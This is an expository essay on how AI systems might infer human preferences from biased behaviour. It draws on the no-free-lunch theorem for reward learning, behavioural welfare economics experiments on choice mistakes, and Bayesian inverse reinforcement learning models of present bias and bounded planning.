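Resource rationality is a more realistic starting point. A learner could assign high probability to planners that make good use of limited time and computation. It would then predict certain biases and not have to treat every regular pattern in behaviour as a preference. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that recent proposals for AI safety have taken up the idea because people have limited cognitive abilities and perhaps no fully rational preferences.

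Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could in theory provide a prior, a set of starting probabilities, for human planners. They object that working out which computations are optimal for a human brain seems extremely difficult in practice, and that the approach assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they regard as certainly false.

The second objection is weaker against the version that Lieder and Griffiths defend, in which people also acquire their mental procedures through development and practice. Those procedures could be adapted to a person's own goals. But to calculate the best procedures, a theorist would have to know something about those goals, which are what the learner is trying to find out.

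Even if the assumption is correct, some ambiguity remains. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers people who weigh the value of information against the effort of getting it. Their choices are consistent with a range of possible values and levels of effort. The same ambiguity arises with anchoring. The point where someone stops adjusting shows roughly how hard they find each step relative to how much they care about accuracy, but not whether both are high or both are low.

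Like near-rationality, this prior makes the anti-greedy planner improbable, because a mind that aimed for the worst outcome would not be using its resources well. But the prior does not exclude the greedy pair, which gets the highest possible reward with almost no thought. The learner would still need a reason to doubt that the person values everything they do.

### Looking inside the mind

The theorem concerns behaviour, so information about how a person reaches a decision might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. Alice calls the bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same action.

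If we could read Alice's thoughts as a computer program, we could check whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But we would first have to know which part of the program represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

Sometimes even a fully understood mechanism is open to several interpretations. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier essay on the same problem, describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then keeps pressing another. Knowing everything about how the machine works does not tell us whether the switch forces it to act against its preference, frees it from a constraint or changes what it enjoys.

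Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that neither behaviour nor internal states can provide an objective measure of goals. One of their reasons is that goals can be described at many levels of detail. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and it is hard to say in general how an observer would distinguish the two. Internal evidence can still be useful even if this leaves the exact goal uncertain. In Alice's case, even rough knowledge of what her thoughts represented would be enough to tell two opposite goals apart.

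### How people recognise each other's mistakes

People routinely infer goals from flawed behaviour, which the theorem seems to forbid. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that we can often tell what someone is trying to do even when they fail, and step in to help. Their system does something similar by modelling people as planning a little way ahead, acting and then planning again. It can recognise a failed attempt because its designers specified how planning can go wrong.

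Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too. Since people often agree about what others want and when others have made mistakes, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. An example is the belief that someone who reaches for a cup and knocks it over did not want to spill the tea. Agreement on such assumptions does not prove them right, but it suggests that a system could use them.

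Asking people what they want also requires a normative assumption. What a person says is part of their policy, so the indifferent planner can produce "I wish I could quit" as easily as it produces the smoking. To use the statement as evidence, the learner has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their wishes. Few would dispute this assumption, but the learner cannot infer it from behaviour alone.

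A few assumptions of this kind can be enough to identify a single reward function. For the person who smokes only at home, all four reward functions are possible at first. If we assume that people make no mistakes about smoking at the office, where cravings are weaker, then this person prefers not to smoke there, and two reward functions remain. If the person also says that they regret the evening cigarettes, and we assume that they mean it, the only one left is that they would rather not smoke in either place. If we had instead assumed that people act on their real preferences at home and say what sounds respectable, we would have concluded from the same behaviour and words that they want their evening cigarette.

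## How to decide which choices are mistakes

A designer who accepts that a learning system needs normative assumptions still has to choose them. Economists have the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They traditionally assume that people are better off with whatever they would choose, but this gives no answer when someone would pick fruit a week ahead but chocolate on the day. Behavioural welfare economists try to judge people's welfare from their choices while allowing that some choices are mistakes. They have proposed several tests for a mistake, and the same choice can count as a mistake under one test but not under another.

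### Rankings that no choice contradicts

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) keep only the rankings that none of a person's choices contradict. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the order of a menu, an irrelevant number or the time of choosing. These conditions may affect a choice but should not matter to someone deciding on the person's behalf. Option x is unambiguously chosen over option y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

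Suppose someone choosing a snack a week ahead ranks fruit first, nuts second and chocolate third, but on the day ranks chocolate first, fruit second and nuts third. They never choose nuts when they could have fruit, so P* ranks fruit above nuts. Chocolate ranks above the other two on the day but below them a week ahead, so P* does not rank it against either. An assistant that followed P* could serve fruit or chocolate, but not nuts. If the order on the day were chocolate, nuts, fruit, the reverse of the advance order, P* would not rank any snack above another, and the assistant could serve any of the three.

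P* can never form a cycle, because if a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, a person offered all three could not choose any of them. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking can add a comparison to those in P* without overruling some choice. If a ranking puts x above y and P* does not, the person must have chosen y at least once when x was available, and the ranking would treat that choice as an error.

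Because P* is based only on what people choose, it cannot identify a mistake on its own. If a smoker lights up whenever cigarettes are available, then smoking P* not smoking, whatever the smoker says about wanting to quit. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to exclude some choices, such as those made when the person was confused or manipulated. But analysts can disagree about which to exclude. One might discard the choice of chocolate on the day on the grounds that temptation distorted it, while another might discard the advance choice of fruit on the grounds that people appreciate a treat properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone cannot settle this disagreement. They also warn that if every conceivable choice counted, conflicts between choices might make them almost useless as a guide.

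Anchoring can make these gaps large. In the cordless keyboard experiment, students with the lowest digits offered about $16 on average and those with the highest about $56. If one person's price moved that far, buying the keyboard would be better under P* below $16 and refusing it would be better above $56, with no ranking in between. Bernheim and Rangel show that in such cases, using P* is equivalent to treating the person under each anchor as a separate person and counting a change as an improvement only if all of them would choose it.

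Random error makes the problem worse, because the definition depends on the word "never". Someone who picks the better of two options 95% of the time has a 99.4% chance of picking the worse one at least once in 100 choices. A system that applied P* directly to a long record of behaviour would end up with hardly any rankings. Its designer would have to replace "never" with "rarely" and choose a threshold for "rarely".

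### Choices that reveal false beliefs

In a 2008 chapter, *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that some choices reveal a person's beliefs, and that an observer who finds a false belief can allow for it when interpreting the person's other choices.

Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads three times. Someone is equally happy to win $10 if the next flip is tails or to win $10 with a 60% chance on a numbered wheel. The prize is the same, so neither a taste for money nor a dislike of risk can explain their indifference. They must believe that tails has a 60% chance, when it has a 50% chance. Now suppose they will pay up to $12 for a ticket that wins a concert seat if the coin lands tails. If they value gambles at their average payoff, an observer who assumed their beliefs were correct would conclude that the seat is worth 12/0.5 = $24 to them.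 Using their actual belief gives 12/0.6 = $20. At the true 50% chance, the ticket is worth only $10 to them, so paying $12 would be a mistake by their own values.

The method could also help with the gym members who bought monthly contracts when paying by the visit would have been cheaper. If they would have bet on going twelve times a month but went only four times, they chose the contract because of a false belief about how often they would go.

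However, the observer has to know the true probability, and experts can get it wrong, as they did with the hot hand. The observer must also assume that the person cares only about the prize, but a fan may bet on the home team out of loyalty. Some disputed choices involve no false belief. For example, a person with present bias may know exactly what exercise would do for them and still stay at home.

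### Asking people to reconsider

Another test is whether people would change their choice after understanding what was wrong with it. The idea goes back to a meeting in Paris in 1952, where the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage a pair of problems. In a common version, one of 100 tickets is drawn. The first problem is a choice between $1 million whichever ticket is drawn and a lottery in which 10 tickets pay $5 million, 89 pay $1 million and one pays nothing. In the second problem, those 89 tickets pay nothing under either option, so the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million.

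Many people take the certain million in the first problem and the chance of $5 million in the second. These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, that whatever is the same in both options should not affect the choice. Savage first made the same choices himself, then changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether ordinary people would agree with Savage or Allais. They gave 29 people problems of this kind with imaginary money. Those who had broken the principle read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Everyone then chose again. Few people changed their answers, and breaking the principle remained the most common response.

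In a 2024 study, Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Before reading the arguments, 60 people broke the principle, and afterwards 61 did. The total barely changed because similar numbers of people switched in each direction. Of the 60 who first broke the principle, 32 switched to obeying it, while 33 of the other 87 switched to breaking it. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations were of the kind Allais had defended. By this test, Savage's original choices were an error, but the same choices were not an error for many other people.

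Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's by asking about the rules before the gambles. They asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted each of six rules to determine their choices. If someone said yes, the experimenters might apply the rule to gambles the person had not seen and pay out the result. About 85% accepted each rule. To check that people were not agreeing to everything, the experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, such as taking C over A if you prefer A to B and B to C. About 10% accepted these.

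The participants then made choices about gambles on which earlier subjects had often broken the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. The experimenters showed people each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and let them change either, both or neither. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 conflicts and gave up the rule in 13%. The results varied greatly between rules.

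| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if A is best of three, choose it from any two | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: changing a part that both gambles share does not matter | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
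| Independence: mixing both gambles with a third does not matter | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the gamble with better chances at every level of prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

(The remaining cases are those where people changed their choices but still broke the rule, or changed both.)

The evidence for mistakes is weak for independence, the rule at stake in the Allais problem. In a follow-up with 500 people online, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts. They also changed their choices to fit the opposite rule in 31% of conflicts with that rule, so some may have been willing to follow any rule they had accepted. Participants with above-average scores on a test of reflective thinking gave up independence about as often as they changed their choices to fit it, while those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices.

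In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data, accounting for repeated observations from each person. They found that people revised their choices to fit a rule more readily than to fit its opposite for only two rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though the effect was smaller. For some of the other rules, the data were unlikely to show a difference even if one existed. Consistency, for example, had the highest revision rate, but there were only seven conflicts with its opposite for comparison.

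### When people break a rule on purpose

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the absurd rules in the earlier experiment had made the sensible ones look better. They dropped the absurd rules and used gambles that gave people a possible reason to break the sensible ones. In this example, a random draw decides which column applies.

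| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30. A has a 42% chance of paying €9 and B has a 38% chance, so A is the better choice under the dominance rule. But if the outcome in the last column occurs, a person who chose A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid that regret could sensibly choose B.

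Herweg and colleagues tested four rules on 237 people in Bonn and let everyone reconsider all their decisions, including those that did not conflict. They called a violation a mistake if the person finally accepted the rule and changed their choices to fit it, and intentional if the person finally rejected the rule and still broke it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. Dominance was the only rule for which mistakes were about as common as intentional violations.

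Neither experiment measures how common mistakes are in everyday life, because both teams picked gambles that were likely to produce violations. Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded revisions only from people who had accepted a rule, leaving out those who had rejected it and then deliberately broken it, which can make violations look more like mistakes. The method Herweg and colleagues used can have the opposite effect, because someone who rejected a rule at the start and later did not bother to change anything would count as breaking it on purpose.

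A revised choice is also made under particular conditions, and it may depend on which arguments the person heard. Nielsen and Rehbeck give it priority because the person then knows more about what the rule implies. That is a good reason, but giving the revised choice priority is still a normative assumption.

### The same errors without risk

An observer could find a similar task with a correct answer instead of asking people to reconsider their choices. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, did this for the patterns that prospect theory describes. People valued sets of 100 boxes containing money. In the lottery version, the experimenter would open one box at random and pay what was inside. In the riskless version, called a mirror, the experimenter would open all the boxes and pay the average.

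If ten of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery offers a 10% chance of $25, while the mirror pays exactly $2.50. Someone who values the lottery at $5 may enjoy long shots, but valuing the mirror at $5 is an error because no chance is involved.

Oprea found the same patterns in both versions, often equally strong. People valued mirrors as if distorting probabilities, although mirrors involved none, and showed apparent loss aversion even when they could not lose. Those who made larger errors with mirrors tended to show stronger patterns with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from people's difficulty in valuing complicated options rather than from their feelings about risk. If so, a system that treated the valuations as preferences would learn people's arithmetic errors.

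Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity: comment*, attribute the match between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing experiment. They found that 75% of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions, and that these people produced the match. The same people chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as participants in previous studies. Someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will value it like one. Data Colada, a blog to which one of the comment's authors contributes, adds that the original paper does not explain how difficulty would lead to these particular errors.

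Oprea replied that errors in valuing mirrors lean toward the classic patterns, and still do so on average among participants who passed the checks. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, then raised the separate problem that the procedure for collecting valuations may not lead people to report what they think the boxes are worth.

The dispute leaves Oprea's main conclusion in doubt, but the design is still useful. A system could give a person a few riskless versions of a problem and measure their errors. If they value these correctly but still pay extra for long shots, the system has better grounds for treating this as a taste. If they overvalue both, an arithmetic error is the more likely explanation, though people could give similar answers in the two tasks for different reasons.

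### Is there a rational person underneath?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the idea, which all these tests can suggest, that each person has consistent preferences that biases keep them from acting on. They argued that behavioural economists no longer assumed that people act like the rational agents of economic theory, but assumed instead that such an agent exists inside each person, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They saw no psychological evidence for this inner agent.

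One of their examples concerns Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria if the cake is displayed prominently and fruit if it is not. Even with perfect attention, memory, self-control and reasoning, Joe might feel more like cake when it is in front of him. Neither choice would then have to be a mistake, contrary to a common view. Since his reasoning would contain no errors, correcting errors would not reveal which dessert he "really" prefers.

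The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct particular mistakes without believing in an inner agent. If Joe, who is allergic to nuts, chose the cake because he wrongly thought it contained none, we can say that he made a mistake without knowing how he would rank every dessert. This seems right, but such correction works only where there is a fact to get wrong, as with the nuts, the coin or the mirrors. It can't settle what to do about Joe's changing appetite, where P* would also leave the cake and the fruit unranked.

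Research on constructed preference raises a similar doubt. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic, who discovered preference reversals, came to think that people often work out a preference when asked for one, in a way that depends on the question, rather than looking up one they already have. The students who priced the keyboard may have had no price in mind until they saw a number.

This problem differs from the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which applies even when a person's values are definite. If people construct their preferences, there may be no definite value to find, and neither a normative assumption nor a brain scan could supply one. A system could ask a thousand times what someone would pay for the keyboard and get an average of $36, but that average would depend on the numbers it had shown.

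However, constructed preferences are not completely arbitrary. Since the anchors mostly left the students' ranking of the products intact, a learner could be confident about some rankings and report a range for the price. The range would reflect the person's lack of a fixed price as well as the learner's ignorance, so the learner should not expect more data to narrow it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether preferences should be the target at all. It argues that people often build their preferences from values and reasons, and that a single number for each option cannot represent those values and reasons. Some values may also be impossible to compare on one scale. Suppose someone cannot decide between becoming a teacher and becoming a musician. If the two careers were exactly equal in value to them, an extra $1,000 a year for teaching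 would decide it. For many people it would not, which suggests that they lack a common measure for the two careers rather than being indifferent between them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as general assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. We already judge doctors and lawyers partly by the standards of their roles. A lawyer can serve a client well without a complete ranking of everything the client might want, but still has to find out what the client wants from the case, and the client may be confused about that. An assistant can use role standards to decide when to ask, warn or refuse, but it still has to recognise people's mistakes.

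### The charge of paternalism

A system that overrules people's choices for their own good is paternalistic, even if it does so to satisfy their "true" preferences. The danger is that the designer's view of a sensible life ends up defining what counts as a mistake. If a system had corrected every clear-cut violation in the Bonn experiment, about seven in ten of its corrections would have overruled a deliberate decision.

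Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein answer the charge with what they call libertarian paternalism. They favour changes that steer people without removing options, such as putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria. They point out that someone has to put the food in some order, so no arrangement is neutral. They also say the aim is to make people better off by those people's own judgement.

The point about the cafeteria is hard to deny, and it also applies to a feed or an assistant, which has to show something first. The appeal to people's own judgement is less secure, because Joe's judgement changes with the display and people's verdicts on the Allais problem change with the arguments they read. Sugden proposes giving people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, instead of trying to work out what they would want without their biases. This accommodates Joe's changing appetite,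 but offers little to a smoker who wants help to resist cigarettes that are always within reach.

Bernheim and Rangel are sympathetic to improving on people's choices, but they want anyone who does so to state openly which choices they are disregarding and why. A learning system could meet that demand by telling the person which choices it considers mistakes and letting them disagree. For errors of fact or arithmetic, telling them may be enough. Someone who overvalues the boxes, for example, can decide for themselves once they hear that the average is $2.50.

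Choices affected by present bias are harder to judge, because the person may already know all the facts. In the morning, a smoker could ask an assistant to refuse any order for cigarettes that evening. If the assistant refused, it would be enforcing one of the smoker's own choices over another, which is easier to defend than enforcing the designer's choice. The designer would still have to decide whether the smoker can cancel the instruction that evening.

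## Inferring preferences with an explicit model of the bias

A designer who has decided that some pattern of choice is a mistake can write it into the planner that the learner assumes. The learner then treats the person's values and the strength of the bias as two unknowns, and infers them together by Bayes' rule:

P(values, bias | choices) ∝ P(choices | values, bias) × P(values) × P(bias)

To find the first term on the right, the learner runs the planner for each combination of values and bias and calculates how probable that combination makes the observed choices. In the gym example, only one combination fitted both the same-day and the advance choices. A shorter or messier record leaves many combinations plausible, and the learner keeps a probability for each.

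The calculation is easiest when the values are already known, as they roughly are for money. *TestBED* (2026), a toolkit for designing informative experiments, includes a test in which a person chooses between a sum today and 100 after a delay. The unknowns are the person's discount rate k, from the hyperbolic formula, and how noisy their choices are. The prior for k centres on 0.014 a day, which makes 100 in 30 days worth about 70 now. Its 95% range includes people who would value the same payment at 98 and others who would value it at 11. The person's choices then narrow the range.

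### Naive and sophisticated planners

Evans and colleagues applied the method to someone walking to find lunch in a small neighbourhood with two donut shops and a vegetarian café. The shortest route to the café passes one of the donut shops, so someone who discounts hyperbolically might set out for the café and end up eating donuts. The designer of the model has to specify what this person expects to do later. A naive planner expects to keep ranking the options as they do now, while a sophisticated planner knows that the ranking will change.

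Suppose a donut brings pleasure worth 10 on arrival and harm of 8 one step later, while lunch at the café is worth 9. Without discounting, the café is better, because the donut's net value is only 2. With k = 1, the person divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d, which gives the options these values at the start of the walk.

| Destination | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
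| Nearer donut shop | 3 | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90 |
| Farther donut shop | 4 | 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 |
| Café, short route | 6 | 9/7 = 1.29 |
| Café, long route | 8 | 9/9 = 1.00 |

The naive planner takes the short route, which passes the farther donut shop. One step from its door, the donut is worth 10/2 − 8/3 = 2.33 and the café, three steps away, is worth 9/4 = 2.25, so the planner goes in. The sophisticated planner foresees this and treats the short route as leading to a donut worth 0.67, so they take the long route, which avoids the temptation.

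Evans and colleagues write both planners as one pair of formulas that refer to each other. In situation s, with rewards discounted as if they were already d steps away, the probability of action a and its expected utility (EU) are

P(a) ∝ exp(β · EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U is the undiscounted value of the action, s′ is the next situation and a′ is what the person expects to do there. The two planners differ only in how they predict a′. The naive planner uses the first formula with the delay at d + 1, as though the future self will still measure delays from today. The sophisticated planner resets the delay to 0, which is how the future self will actually choose. The planner fits in a short program, and a designer can add another bias by changing a line or two.

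### What a short walk reveals

To infer preferences from an observed walk, Evans and colleagues have the learner consider many possible people, who differ in how much they value each restaurant, what they believe, how steeply they discount the future, how noisily they choose, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of present bias. The learner starts by treating all values of each quantity within a limited range as equally likely. It then calculates how likely each combination was to produce the walk.

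If the person walks to the farther donut shop, the learner infers that they either choose very erratically or are naive, because someone who simply wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop. A naive person must value the café more than the donuts, since they set out for it, but not enough to resist the donuts on the way. In the example above, with the other numbers fixed, the café's value must lie between 6.3 and 9.3. The long route implies a narrower range, from 8.1 to 9.3, because a sophisticated person who valued the café above 9.3 would take the short route and expect to resist the donuts.

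False beliefs add further explanations for the person's route. Suppose the long route also leads past a noodle shop that is closed. The person may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café. The learner cannot rule this out from one walk, but it can infer which preferences fit which beliefs. The person probably likes noodles a lot if they were confident that the shop was open, but the walk is no evidence about noodles if they knew it was closed. If the learner reported only its single best guess, the report would omit these connections and would not show that asking whether the person knew about the closure could resolve the uncertainty.

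In one example, a person eats lunch three times, twice at a donut shop and once at a café after taking a longer route. When the model includes present bias, the learner infers a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Without present bias, it infers that the person prefers donuts and attributes the café trip to random error.

A simplified calculation shows how a person can be judged more likely to prefer the option they choose less often. Suppose one explanation, that the person prefers the café but finds donuts tempting, gives each of the three trips a probability of 30%, or 0.027 for all three. The other explanation, that the person prefers donuts but is erratic, gives each donut trip 60% and the long detour 5%, or 0.018 for all three. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the first ends up with a probability of 0.027/0.045 = 60%. If the second explanation assumed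 less erratic choices, with probabilities of 70%, 70% and 2%, the figure would rise to 73%. In the full model, the probability also rises above 0.59 as the prior probability of very noisy choice falls.

The conclusion is therefore only slightly more likely than not to be right. It depends on an assumption about noise that we cannot test with data from three lunches, and on the normative assumption that the undiscounted values are what the person really prefers.

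### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether people draw the same conclusions. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw one of the two walks after twice seeing the same person go straight to the café. They knew that the person had accurate information about the restaurants. Participants then rated four explanations, including wanting a change and enjoying a long walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one.

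The second experiment left out the earlier walks and the assurance about what the person knew. 31 people explained the naive walk in their own words, and 40 explained the sophisticated one. Many wrote that the person did not know about the nearer donut shop, or had expected the noodle shop to be open. People and the model had the same three top explanations for each walk, and both rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences as more likely than temptation. The model rates temptation lower because temptation produces these walks only if the values fall in a narrow range, whereas a false belief produces them for many different values.

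In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% judged that the person preferred the café. This is close to the model's 0.59, but it supports the model only weakly because an even split is within the margin of error. Evans and colleagues give that margin as 7 points, and the usual 95% formula for 50 people gives about 14. The result does show that about half of the judges did not simply count visits.

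Agreement with human judges is also an indirect test. Nobody took these walks, so there was no real preference to check the inferences against, and people may share mistaken ideas about each other. Evans and colleagues list a better standard as one priority for later work.

### Biases as edits to one equation

Present bias is one of many possible departures from ideal planning. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a way to write a range of them in the same form. They start from the Bellman equation, which ideal planners in reinforcement learning satisfy. It defines the value V of a situation as the reward from the best next action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, averaged over the possible outcomes:

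V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r + γV(s′)]

A person who solves this equation correctly plans perfectly. Changing one part of the equation models a person with a particular bias, and a parameter sets how strong the bias is.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| max | Better actions are only more likely | Random error, as in the Boltzmann model |
| P | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are | Illusion of control |
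| P | Good or bad outcomes seem more likely than they are | Optimism or pessimism |
| r | Large amounts shrink, and losses get their own weight | A simple form of prospect theory |
| The sum of r and V | The largest reward replaces the total | Judging an experience by its most intense moment |
| γ | The future counts for less, or for nothing after a few steps | Short-sightedness |
| γ | The discount takes a hyperbolic form | Hyperbolic discounting |

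Chan and colleagues then measured how well a learner could infer rewards from people with each bias. They simulated the people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the learner's answer. Measuring it from behaviour or interviews would first require assuming something about the person's biases.

The main tests used 20 small random worlds. Each had ten situations and two actions, and each action led by chance to one of two situations. Three of the situations gave rewards, each with four possible sizes, which makes 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule. Chan and colleagues scored it by −log of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. A learner that kept all 64 candidates equally likely would score log 64, or 4.16.

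When the person had a systematic bias and the learner assumed the Boltzmann model, the learner could do worse than if it had learned nothing. In one test world, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the distance they consider. The Boltzmann learner assumes that the person has considered both rewards, and concludes that the distant one cannot be much larger.

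An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many of the tests, a learner with the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than the Boltzmann learner. The type did not have to be exactly right either. Some simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and a learner that modeled them as discounting the future steeply still beat the Boltzmann learner. A learner that made the opposite error did too. This is encouraging for designers who have to rely on published estimates of a bias.

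### How a bias can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a learner with 30 steps of behaviour and a correct model of the person could do better when the person was biased than when the person was rational. This held for at least one strength of every type of bias except the one based on prospect theory. The researchers had expected a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from. Strong optimism was the most informative bias. At the best setting, someone facing an even chance of 1 or 0 would act as if the chance of 1 were 96%.

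Their driving simulation illustrates the reason. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, but also wants to keep up speed. The learner has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight, so the manoeuvre gives the learner no information about it. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead merges if speed matters little but starts to overtake by going off the road if it matters a lot, so the learner can infer something about the weight from what the driver does.

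With four equally likely weights, each has a probability of 25%. After watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead, the learner's typical probability for the true weight was still 25%. It was 44% for the driver who planned five steps ahead and 50% for the one who planned three.

Random error can help for the same reason. A rational person always takes the better of two options, however small the difference in reward, while a Boltzmann chooser takes it more often when the difference is larger. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a rational person's behaviour gives no information about the reward, while a Boltzmann chooser's complete policy identifies it exactly.

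These benefits are harder to obtain than the protection that a rough model gives. Chan and colleagues point out that a learner needs a precise model of the bias to gain from it, and many strengths of bias made inference worse even when the learner knew them exactly. The comparison with rational behaviour also used the best strength of each type of bias, and there is no reason to expect a real person's bias to have that strength. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That might work in a driving simulator, but few people would want to drive that way on a real road.

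### People who plan only a few steps ahead

Jain and Lieder suggest that present bias might reflect the effort of planning, which grows as people look further ahead. They use Bayesian IRL to estimate how hard each person finds it to plan.

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends on how good it is, but not on how hard it is to discover that it is good. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, imagine someone in a maze who goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out but not longer, the person settles for the blue star. The Boltzmann model predicts the same choice both times. A learner that accounted for how far ahead the person could plan would infer that they still wanted the orange star, and could help by giving a hint at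 the first turning.

Jacob and colleagues therefore treat the amount of planning as a hidden quantity and infer it along with the rewards. This is practical for planning methods that improve an answer step by step, because simulating 20 steps of planning also shows what someone would do after 1, 2 or 10. In simulated mazes, their model predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. Their model also inferred almost perfectly how far ahead each simulated person planned. Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to its less accurate estimates of the rewards.

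The advantage was much smaller on real behaviour. In human chess games, where the goal is known, the model predicted 44.17% of moves, against 43.77% for a competing model that varied how much players relied on search instead of instinct. In a game where one player describes a colour for another to pick out, it was about as accurate as a Boltzmann model. Its estimates of planning were still informative, since they rose with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move.

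Modeling a person as a limited planner can also explain their failures. In the model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use, a randomly chosen budget limits how far a person searches for a plan before acting. In one of their tests, a person in a maze tries to collect one of three gems. Some of the gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The person may use a key on the first door without noticing a second door behind it, and lock themselves out for good.

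When eight people watched ten such attempts and guessed the goal, their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with the model's and 0.51 with a Boltzmann model's. This small pilot measured agreement with human judges. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the model on 150 attempts by five real people in each of two tasks. Three quarters of the way through an attempt, it picked the right goal out of three gems 79% of the time and the right word out of five 73% of the time. These figures are more relevant to learning what people want, although both tasks were puzzles with short lists of possible goals.

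*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) separates mistakes into misremembering the goal, planning badly and slipping while carrying out a good plan. Someone who steps out of the house and turns straight back may have slipped, but if they turn back at the bus stop, they probably forgot to plan for their keys.

In one test, a person stacks lettered blocks to spell "pear" but builds "paer". Human judges recognised the intended word immediately, while the Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". In the gem maze, judges identified the goal as soon as the person wasted a key on its first door. The Boltzmann model shifted towards the only gem that the person could still reach, so an assistant relying on that model would have helped fetch the wrong gem.

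The model with separate mistakes had a correlation of 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people across all the mazes, and of 0.86 with those of 27 people across all the word tasks. However, simpler models did slightly better on slips in the maze, and the Boltzmann model also did well in the word task when a bad plan took only one or two moves to undo. Random error seems to explain small mistakes adequately, but not mistakes that change where a person ends up.

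The judges could infer the intended goal without identifying the mistake. When Alanqary and colleagues asked them to describe the mistakes in the word task, the judges correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

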